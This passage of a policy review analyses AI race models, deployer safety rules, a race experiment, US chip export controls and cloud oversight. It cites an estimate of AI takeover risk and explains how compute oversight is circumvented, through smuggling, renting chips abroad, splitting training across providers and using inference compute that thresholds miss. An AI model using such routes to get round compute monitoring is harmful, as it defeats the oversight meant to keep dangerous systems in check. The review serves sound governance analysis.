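| Four | 0.43 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | – | – | – | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In this model, going from three labs to two lowers the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while a common rule lowers it by 69 and keeps all three labs in business. With only one lab (N = 1), the formula reduces to r, so a monopolist would choose the pace that the common rule sets. The danger comes from labs choosing their pace separately. A government that could enforce one pace would therefore have little need to reduce the number of labs. Concentration would help mainly by making the rule easier to enforce, which the model does not cover.

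The common rule in the table is extreme because it nearly stops capability research for almost six years. Gan also calculates the best rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months. Under that rule, the labs spend 7.7 per cent of their compute on research and the probability of catastrophe is 47 per cent, only slightly lower than when two labs race.

The 75 per cent in the table is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. The 50 per cent research share for three labs is also an assumption, since Gan chose k to produce it. The model calculates what happens when the number of labs or the rules change from that starting point.

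Some of the results are implausible. With four labs, 95 per cent of compute goes to capability research and 5 per cent to safety, which leaves none for serving customers. A real company would lose its revenue, and probably its investors, well before that point. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs to isolate the incentive to race, so the model probably overstates how far a fourth lab would push the others towards capability research.

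The case for delay also depends on labs learning about safety while they wait, because a slower lab spends more months with a dangerous system, which adds hazard. If nobody learned anything from safety research, V would be negative in the baseline, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. Short takeoffs cause a similar problem, because no value of k makes three labs settle at a 50 per cent research share if the full-speed period is less than about 13 months.

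### A lower assumed risk

Gan repeats the three-lab calculation with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule lowers that probability to 3.8 per cent. The racing hurdle is 1.7 per cent a month, about seven times that of the common rule, compared with 33 times in the baseline. Competition still does harm, but much less. Gan does not give results for two or four labs at this level of risk, so the model's most direct comparison of market structures comes from the 75 per cent scenario.

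The assumed risk also affects which remedy works better. In the baseline, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent if the prize no longer depended on speed. If the prize still depended on speed but each lab counted the full hazard it created for the others, the probability would be 33 per cent. At the lower risk, counting the full hazard works better. Labs would then spend 3.1 per cent of their compute on research, compared with 5.2 per cent if the prize no longer depended on speed.

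Gan takes the 25 per cent from a forecasting group's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. The calibration fails below about 11.8 per cent, because impatience and disregard for other labs' losses would be enough to push research above 50 per cent even with no prize for speed. Someone who accepts the survey figures can still believe that labs race, but cannot use these calculations to say how much the prize contributes.

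Even the common rule maximises only the labs' joint profits and excludes losses outside the industry, where most of the people at risk are. A government that counted those losses would have a reason to set an even slower pace.

### More labs, slower research

The table is based on Gan's assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, so each lab becomes less dangerous when another enters. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect on incentives. It seems more natural to suppose that each lab has its own chance of losing control of a system, and that a new lab adds to the total hazard.

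If each lab's hazard is fixed at its level in the three-lab case, the formula becomes

hurdle = 3r + 3k(1 − 1/N)p

With Gan's values, the hurdle is 7.5 per cent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three labs, each extra competitor makes the others slightly more willing to wait, because the prize is a smaller part of the industry's value. Each lab would do the same share of research with five labs as with two.

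If each lab does the same amount of research, five labs create two and a half times the hazard of two, and Gan finds that total risk still rises with every added lab from one to five. This is a numerical result for one set of assumptions and does not hold for every version of the model. But it means that a regulator who sees each developer slow down after a new one enters cannot conclude that the industry has become safer.

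Each new lab in Gan's model also brings its own compute. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn instead hold the industry's total resources fixed. According to Gan's summary, they find that splitting the same resources among more developers shifts them towards speed. In the short run, their assumption may better fit developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their hardware from the same few cloud companies, because a newcomer may take chips that a rival would have used. Over several years, new demand could pay for more data centres, making Gan's assumption the better fit.

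If two labs merge and keep all their compute, the industry has one fewer competitor but the same total compute. Gan's comparison of three labs with two removes a lab and its compute together, so it doesn't show what such a merger would do.

### Publication, lone restraint and audits

In Gan's model, labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each published all its capability findings immediately. They would share one frontier, so no lab could gain a lead by hurrying. Any lab that advanced the frontier would speed up its rivals and raise the danger for everyone, including itself, so each would weigh the whole hazard against the benefit of arriving sooner.

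Gan's result assumes complete and immediate publication. A lab that delays publishing keeps a head start, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race on that research. Current open-weight releases fall well short of this condition, because publishing a model's parameters, unlike publishing findings, doesn't necessarily reveal how the developer trained the model or what it is working on next.

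Publication has risks that the model omits. Gan acknowledges that findings would reach foreign rivals. The model also covers only the hazard of labs losing control of their own systems, and leaves out criminals or hostile governments misusing published findings. Publishing everything might end the race among a few labs while giving dangerous capabilities to many other people, and the model cannot be used to compare the two effects.

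Restraint by a single lab reduces the risk much less than a rule that applies to all labs. If one of three labs cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is about 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. The restrained lab also gives up most of its chance of winning the prize, so a voluntary pledge would be hard to keep.

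If one lab slows down slightly in an even race, its rivals slow down too only if the prize divided by the value of one lab's ordinary business is more than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. That ratio is 3 in Gan's baseline, while N(N − 2) is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. One lab's restraint would encourage its rival to slow down in a two-lab race, but would give the others a reason to speed up in a four-lab race. This is one way that having fewer labs makes voluntary restraint more useful.

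Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so it leaves the hurdle unchanged. To estimate the most that audits might achieve, Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute. The labs respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. With a common rule on speed as well, it would be 4.1 per cent.

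More safety work still helps in this calculation, though faster research cancels some of the benefit. The conclusion that the accord would not slow the race follows from treating audits only as extra safety effort. An auditor's findings could also slow a company down by persuading its board to postpone an AI model, but the formal model does not include this possibility. Gan says the formal model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work.

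### Pacing when rivals can hide

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, looks at whether two firms can sustain a slower pace over time. According to Gan, the firms choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold, and either firm can cause a disaster that harms both. They can race for ever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. A slower pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

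This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous, because information plays a different role in the two models. In a single race to the finish, a team that knows a rival's position can judge how much caution to give up. When firms are trying to keep to a slower pace, each needs to know that the other is doing the same. Gan makes a similar point about a common rule, under which a lab that secretly speeds up still improves its odds of winning the prize.

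Disclosure between developers could therefore be harmful before they agree on a pace but necessary afterwards, to assure each that the others are complying. An inspector might provide that assurance without revealing who is ahead, by telling each developer only whether the others are complying. Neither model includes such an inspector. The arrangement would be easier to run with two or three developers than with twenty, which is a point in favour of concentration.

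### Developers and the firms that build on them

The models discussed so far leave out companies that adapt a developer's model for their own products. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study how safety rules affect a general-purpose developer and a specialist that builds on its model. The two first agree how to share revenue, then the developer invests in safety, and then the specialist adds more. Revenue is proportional to the final level of safety. Each firm's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, so doubling an improvement quadruples its cost.

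With the cost and revenue parameters set to 1 and revenue shared equally, the developer raises safety from 0 to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose the government now requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below its current 0.50. The developer can then stop investing and leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist spends 0.49² = 0.2401 and receives 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in the market. The developer receives 0.245 without spending anything, more than the 0.1875 it made before. The final level of safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

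A lower minimum can reduce safety more. At 0.38, the developer still prefers to invest nothing, and safety falls by nearly a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer returns to its original investment and the rule has no effect. Without any rule, the developer could not shift the work to the specialist, because the specialist would add only its usual 0.25.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, there is always a minimum below the unregulated level that backfires if it applies only to the specialist and both firms receive part of the revenue. The range of minimums that backfire is wider when the developer gets a larger share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level does not backfire.

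Rules that bind both firms can make both better off. In the same example, suppose the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1. Final safety doubles, and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The firms could not rely on a private promise to do this, because once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75. A binding rule removes that risk for the developer. This may sometimes be why companies ask for regulation, although the model doesn't rule out less admirable motives.

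Whether safety regulation backfires depends on how firms respond to each other's safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing firms and finds that a minimum standard never lowers total safety investment, whether it applies to the developer or to the firms. In one example, travel agencies use chatbots that may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies pay for the resulting accidents, and either they or the developer can reduce the number of accidents by collecting more safety training data.

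Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues using a simple cost function and not modelling bargaining and competition directly. In Tsoy's model, each extra piece of data costs the same but helps less than the one before, so a travel agency aims for a certain total level of safety and makes up whatever the developer leaves out. A legal minimum below that total changes nothing, because the agency would have reached it anyway. In the earlier example, by contrast, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever it receives, and does more only when the law requires it.

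The developer in Tsoy's model also has less to gain from shifting safety work to its customer. It negotiates its fee after choosing how much to invest, and a customer that has to do more safety work will pay a lower fee. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms have already fixed their shares of revenue by that point, so the developer doesn't share the specialist's extra cost.

A regulator deciding whether to cover only the deployment layer would need to know which description fits the companies that deploy AI. If they test it and fix the problems they find, a weak rule is probably harmless. If they do a set amount of work and trust the supplier for the rest, a weak rule could reduce safety. Covering both the developer and the deployer is the safer choice under either model, as long as the standards are not too strict. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and warns that a very strict standard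 could drive the developer out of the market or make customers give up the technology.

### Competition among deployers

Tsoy also finds that competing travel agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from the others. With m firms and a measure g of how similar their products are, from 0 to 1, each firm's reward for cutting its costs exceeds the industry's by a factor of

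(2 + g(m − 2)) / (2 − g)

If g is 0.5, the factor is 1.33 for two firms and 2.33 for five. The chance to take something from a rival, which makes labs in Gan's model race, improves safety here because an agency wins customers by having fewer accidents.

More competitors don't always produce more safety. A firm sells less when it is one of five than when it is one of two, so it saves less by preventing accidents. In the same example, its reward for cutting its costs is about 32 per cent lower. Each firm invests less as the number of competitors grows, though still more than the industry as a whole would choose. With enough customers, the developer's own investment raises total investment again, because one improvement to the model serves them all.

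The developer, however, may invest too little. Its safety work benefits every customer, but because it negotiates with each one separately, it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. The customers would gain by jointly paying for more safety work, but separate negotiations don't produce such a deal. When customers also invest in safety, they make up the shortfall, but several firms then pay for similar work. When only the developer invests, the shortfall makes every product built on the model less safe. According to Tsoy, a subsidy for the developer's safety work could help.

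Tsoy's main model has a single developer, so it cannot show whether concentration among developers is good or bad. An appendix sketches an extension with several developers, in which competition lowers the fees that customers pay and leaves safety investment unchanged. This would suggest that the number of developers has little effect on ordinary safety work, but the extension depends on switching being costly for customers. Without that cost, developers would undercut each other until none made a profit.

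These results apply only to limited harms such as toxic language and bad advice. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. A travel agency pays for much of the damage its chatbot does, through lost customers or fines, but a lab in Gan's paper can destroy its competitors' businesses and cause much wider damage. Competition may therefore encourage safety where customers notice failures and the responsible firm bears the cost, and discourage it where the harm falls mostly on others. A regulator could reasonably want many competing chatbot companies and a common rule for the few developers of the most dangerous models.

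### An experiment with pairs of players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and also paid more in that round whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

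The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split them. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback, which reached 10, 60 or 90 per cent for someone who always chose Unsafe. Only players who won or tied could have a setback, and those who did lost all their earnings.

The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often at both levels of risk.

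The lack of a difference is striking because the expected payoffs were so different. A player who always chose Unsafe against an opponent who always chose Safe would earn 121.6 points over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, if there were no setback. With the risk of a setback included, the expected value is 48.6 points at a 60 per cent risk and 12.2 at 90 per cent. Two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Participants may not have worked this out, or may have paid more attention to their opponent than to the risk.

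The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest of the other patterns in the data was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round. In the two fullest versions of the analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 80 to 90 per cent for a player who had just chosen Safe and was at the average position in the race.

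The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of race position was in the opposite direction. In the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, the effects of the opponent's last move and of falling behind both narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.057 and p = 0.064, respectively).

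The evidence on low risk is also unclear. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent condition after seeing that participants' behaviour differed from their original model. Their regressions suggest that people chose Unsafe less often at the two higher risks, though the difference is not significant after the first round. A caption in the same paper describes a significant difference in the opposite direction. The researchers also fitted an evolutionary model in which some players copy their opponent's last move. The model reproduced the broad pattern, but the best fit required a lot of random behaviour, so it adds little independent support.

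The finding about opponents is still useful as a hypothesis. If developers respond to what their rivals have just done, one visibly reckless release could make the others less careful, and an early common rule might prevent that. But the participants were individuals playing a short game for small stakes, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the danger in Gan's model comes from harm to everyone.

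The experiment also had exactly two players in every race, so it cannot test whether competitors behave more safely when there are fewer of them. A direct test would run the same game with two, three and five players and make at least some setbacks hurt the whole group.

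## The compute layer: the record of chip export controls and cloud oversight

In Gan's model, a common rule on speed lowers the risk far more than removing a competitor does, but the model assumes the rule is enforced. Many proposals for enforcing such a rule start with compute. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the results are the best available test of that approach.

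### The case for regulating through compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to regulate AI through its hardware. First, outsiders can detect large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Second, whoever holds a chip can deny other people access to it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. Third, chips are easy to count, and their speed and memory are easy to measure. Fourth, very few companies make them.

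Sastry and colleagues also rate the other inputs to AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Countable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

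The ratings are judgements, but there is a good reason for the gap between compute and the rest. Two people cannot use the same chip's capacity at the same time, whereas anyone can easily copy a dataset or an algorithm. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

A trained model is hard to detect, so a regulator who relies on controlling hardware has to act before training ends. After that, a copy can run on a small amount of unmonitored compute, and someone may steal the parameters even if the developer never publishes them. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment alone would not prevent the most severe harms.

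Proponents of regulating AI through compute acknowledge the approach's limits. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, some narrow models are dangerous without much compute, and buyers who cannot get chips legally have a reason to smuggle them or build their own. The export controls have run into at least the last problem.

### What cloud providers could do for a regulator

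Many developers rent their chips, so the companies that own the data centres could do some of the regulator's work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for these companies: securing models against theft, keeping records of who uses large amounts of compute, verifying what customers tell the government, and cutting off customers who break the rules. Governments already rely on airlines to check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and on banks to keep records to prevent money laundering.

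A cloud provider probably has enough information to estimate a training run's size. The calculation is

training compute = number of chips × top speed × share of top speed achieved × time

Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A customer who runs 10,000 of them for 90 days at 40 per cent of that speed performs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The cloud provider knows from its billing records how many chips the customer used and for how long, and basic technical data would probably show whether the customer was training a model or running one.

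Without access to a customer's code and data, a cloud provider cannot see what data the customer used or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" services will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else. Until then, a provider can tell a regulator that someone is training a large model but not whether the model is safe.

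Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover companies' internal use of compute as well, but Google and Meta run their own data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves, which is not an independent check. The scheme also needs other countries to take part, because customers could otherwise move their work to places with weaker oversight.

### The controls from October 2022 to December 2026

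The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the chip controls. Its October 2022 rules restricted China's ability to buy or make advanced chips, and BIS strengthened the rules a year later. In December 2024, it extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). In the same rule, BIS claimed US jurisdiction over more foreign-made goods.

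The Biden administration issued two further rules in its last days. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for the factories that make and package chips, which must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The much broader AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country group, and would have controlled the export of some models' parameters.

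In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced under President Trump that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It formally rescinded the rule 18 months later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies were unsure in the meantime which parts of the rule still applied. The rescission also removed the control on model parameters, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

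The administration also relaxed controls on some chips. By the end of 2025 it had authorised exports to China of the H20 and H200, which are less advanced than Nvidia's newest chips, according to Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China*. A year later Nvidia said it had stopped selling the licensed H200s.

Export policy tightened again in November 2026. Until then, Chinese companies could rent the most advanced chips in other countries, although they could not buy them, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". It also covers companies from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo.

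A chip's score on this measure is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, just below the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. The limit still allows a Chinese company to do serious work at a foreign data centre, but not to train a frontier model there in a reasonable time.

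The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is American. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, and BIS will decide each application separately. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) reports that the rule exempts some systems that recommend products or posts, but not if they include generative models.

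Congress may go further. The Chip Security Act would require checks against smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The measures had not yet become law.

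### Whether the chokepoint could be enforced

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and compares this with the compute of one or two leading AI supercomputers in early 2026. If each chip was roughly as fast as an H100, the total would be about a quarter of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Smuggling is hard to measure, and the estimate doesn't show how many of the chips reached frontier developers. The number of prosecutions would be no better as a measure, because it rises with police effort as well as with smuggling.

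The largest known case involves allegations against Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. According to Excélsior, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Megaspeed had helped move about $12 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China between March 2024 and June 2025. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) gives the American government's timeline, in which the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month.

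If the reported dates are right, the shipments continued for at least five months after the investigation began and ended the month Nvidia stopped selling. Concentration probably helped, because investigators could ask one company for the records and that company could cut off the buyer without waiting for a court. But the investigators did not ask until May 2025, and Nvidia had a commercial reason not to look closely at a large customer.

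The controls in force before November 2026 did not clearly forbid renting chips abroad. BIS now makes claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The projections were made before the new rule took effect. If they are right, ending all remote access at the end of 2026 would cut China's AI compute by a quarter, and the rule would not reach the other three quarters.

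The same article reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which cannot legally be exported to China. He made the claim in a social media post, so it needs independent confirmation. It would also matter how the companies got access to the chips, because smuggling would be evidence of weak enforcement, while renting them abroad would point to a gap in the rule.

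The controls still seem to have had some effect, since Chinese companies would have little reason to rent chips in Malaysia or pay smugglers if they could buy the best ones at home. But a regulator who needed to keep a particular developer below a fixed amount of compute could not have relied on the controls.

Chinese-made chips could eventually make the chokepoint less important. Huawei already makes AI chips, and every restriction on Nvidia gives Chinese customers another reason to buy them. The controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to slow this down. Sastry and colleagues mention an argument that manufacturers could make high-end chips without ASML's most advanced machines, though much less efficiently. Eastland reports that ASML still expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so Chinese factories are still buying a lot of foreign equipment. The Match Act aims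 to stop those sales, but it would depend on cooperation from the Dutch and Japanese governments.

### Whether the government kept the rules in place

Smuggling is a failure to enforce a rule, but some of the biggest changes in chip policy happened because the government withdrew its own rules or delayed using them. In the clearest example, BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before enforcing it, so nobody knows whether a worldwide licensing system would have worked.

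Commercial pressure also stopped the Gain AI Act in 2025. The act would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. According to Eastland, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed the act from that year's defence bill.

Diplomatic pressure may have protected Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. ETV Bharat reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Commerce had the powers it needed to gather evidence, but it was part of a government that wanted to protect a trade truce.

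China can retaliate through chokepoints of its own. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November 2026 rule. China had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to end later that month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. A government that restricts one concentrated stage of the supply chain has to consider that a rival may restrict another.

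A scandal contributed a good deal to the tightening in late 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials suspected of working for China. Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board directly, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats had also just won both houses of Congress. The House had already passed a bill to close the remote-access gap, which had existed since 2022.

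BIS does not seem to have been in charge of the new rule either. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury and the State Department helped draft the rule, according to NDTV.

The new rule may not last. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that during his November visit to China, Trump suggested Nvidia might be able to sell Blackwell chips there in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. A developer planning a data centre over that period could reasonably expect the rules to change again.

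Concentration seems to have made the export controls easier to enforce but harder to maintain. The government could restrict a whole industry through Nvidia, but Nvidia was one of the country's most valuable companies, and its chief executive could make his case to the president.

### Customer checks and chip location checks

The United States came close to requiring cloud providers to check their customers generally. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers using frontier-scale compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the detailed rule Commerce had proposed under it does not appear to have taken effect.

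Part of the idea returned in the November 2026 rule. Exporters now have to ask foreign data centres how they check their customers, including who ultimately owns them, and keep records of the answers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre can't or won't give enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping any chips. This makes chip suppliers responsible for the cloud companies' record keeping, and cloud companies have a strong incentive to cooperate because they need more chips every year.

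But the rule has little to do with safety. The check covers whether a customer's parent company is in China, but not what the customer is training or how carefully, so a reckless American developer would pass.

Proposals for location checks have moved faster. In one method, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is harder to interpret because ordinary network delays, as well as distance, could cause it.

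The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require some such mechanism on exported chips within a year of becoming law. The bill does not specify timed signals, and the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that inspections should be random and that a year is too long to wait. The first point is persuasive, because inspectors learn much less from an expected visit.

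At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign AI cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. The law did not yet require this, and the announcement came days before Nvidia's chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia is using its market position for enforcement, at least to some extent, but this also means that a supplier is checking its own customers.

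A regulator would need both location checks and customer checks. A chip that stays in Malaysia passes every location check, even if a company in Beijing rents it. A customer check would identify that company but would not detect if someone later moved the chip to another country. Neither check would show whether the model being trained was dangerous.

### From a rival state to a domestic developer

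Export controls aim to keep chips from a rival country, so they are only indirect evidence about domestic safety rules, which would normally let a developer keep its chips as long as it complied. No American developer appears to have lost access to compute for breaking a safety rule.

Compute rules should be easier to enforce domestically than abroad. Inspectors can visit a data centre in Texas, and courts can fine its owner or order it to shut down. The developer also has staff, investors and customers who want it to obey the law. The smuggling estimates therefore probably overstate how hard a domestic compute rule would be to enforce.

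Keeping a domestic rule in place might be harder. Restrictions on China had bipartisan support and targeted a foreign country, yet governments still weakened or delayed several of them. A domestic rule would restrict American companies that the government wants to stay ahead of China. The history of the Diffusion Rule is therefore more worrying for domestic safety regulation than the number of smuggled chips.

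### How long the chokepoint might last

Even a well-enforced rule becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A capability that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in two years. A law that applied only above 10²⁶ would then not cover new models with that capability. It would still cover the largest new models, but it would miss many that would have been at the frontier two years earlier.

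A regulator could lower the threshold each time, but that would bring in more developers and gradually erase the advantage of having only a few firms to watch.

Better algorithms affect chip controls differently, because a leading developer can use them too. If the leader has r times as much compute as a rival, and the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, the rival reaches the leader's present capability after

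delay = h × log₂(r)

With a tenfold compute advantage and a halving time of 12 months, the delay is about 40 months. It falls to about 20 months if the halving time is six months, or if the halving time stays at 12 months but the rival doubles its compute each year. The formula assumes that the rival learns about new methods at once, so secrecy would lengthen the delay.

A control meant to keep one country ahead can succeed for as long as the gap remains, but a rule meant to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation can only delay its spread, because developing the capability requires enough compute, regardless of how much others have. In this example the delay would be between 20 and 40 months, which is useful only if someone uses the time to develop defences.

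Spreading training across several sites makes compute harder to monitor. During training, chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model, which is easiest when they share a building. Methods that exchange updates less often let developers combine distant data centres. A legal threshold on total operations still covers such a run, but if 10²⁶ operations are split evenly between ten cloud providers, each provider sees only 10²⁵. Someone has to add up the ten providers' records to find the total. The high concentration of cloud computing makes this easier.

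BIS already treats this problem as real. Its November 2026 rule adds together the compute in "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system. Morrison Foerster identifies the method for adding up this compute as one of the main issues for companies to raise in comments on the rule.

The growing use of compute after initial training weakens thresholds in a third way. Developers can improve a finished model with further training, or run it for longer on each question. If a model normally uses 10¹⁵ operations on an answer, running it for 100 times as long raises that to 10¹⁷. The answer may be much better, but the training compute, and therefore the model's legal status, stays the same. A law can explicitly count further training towards the total, but counting the compute used on longer answers is much harder because users decide how much to use after the developer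 has released the model.

Chip controls work better against large deployments than small ones. Running a model for millions of users can take far more total compute than training it, so a company with few chips can't offer a powerful model widely. A single user needs much less compute, so Sastry and colleagues expect compute rules to work poorly against small deployments, especially when a model's parameters are public. A small criminal group may need only one copy of an open-weight model, so chip controls that limit how many copies a country can run may not stop it.

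## Laws on data and models: who is covered and what regulators can see

AI safety laws regulate developers directly, whereas chip controls regulate the hardware they use. The main safety laws are the European Union's AI Act and three American state laws: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315. The United States has no comparable federal statute.

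### Four laws for a few developers

The three state laws cover almost the same companies. Each applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, and places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the thresholds "materially identical". California and New York also require the same safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a company can write one set of documents for both states.

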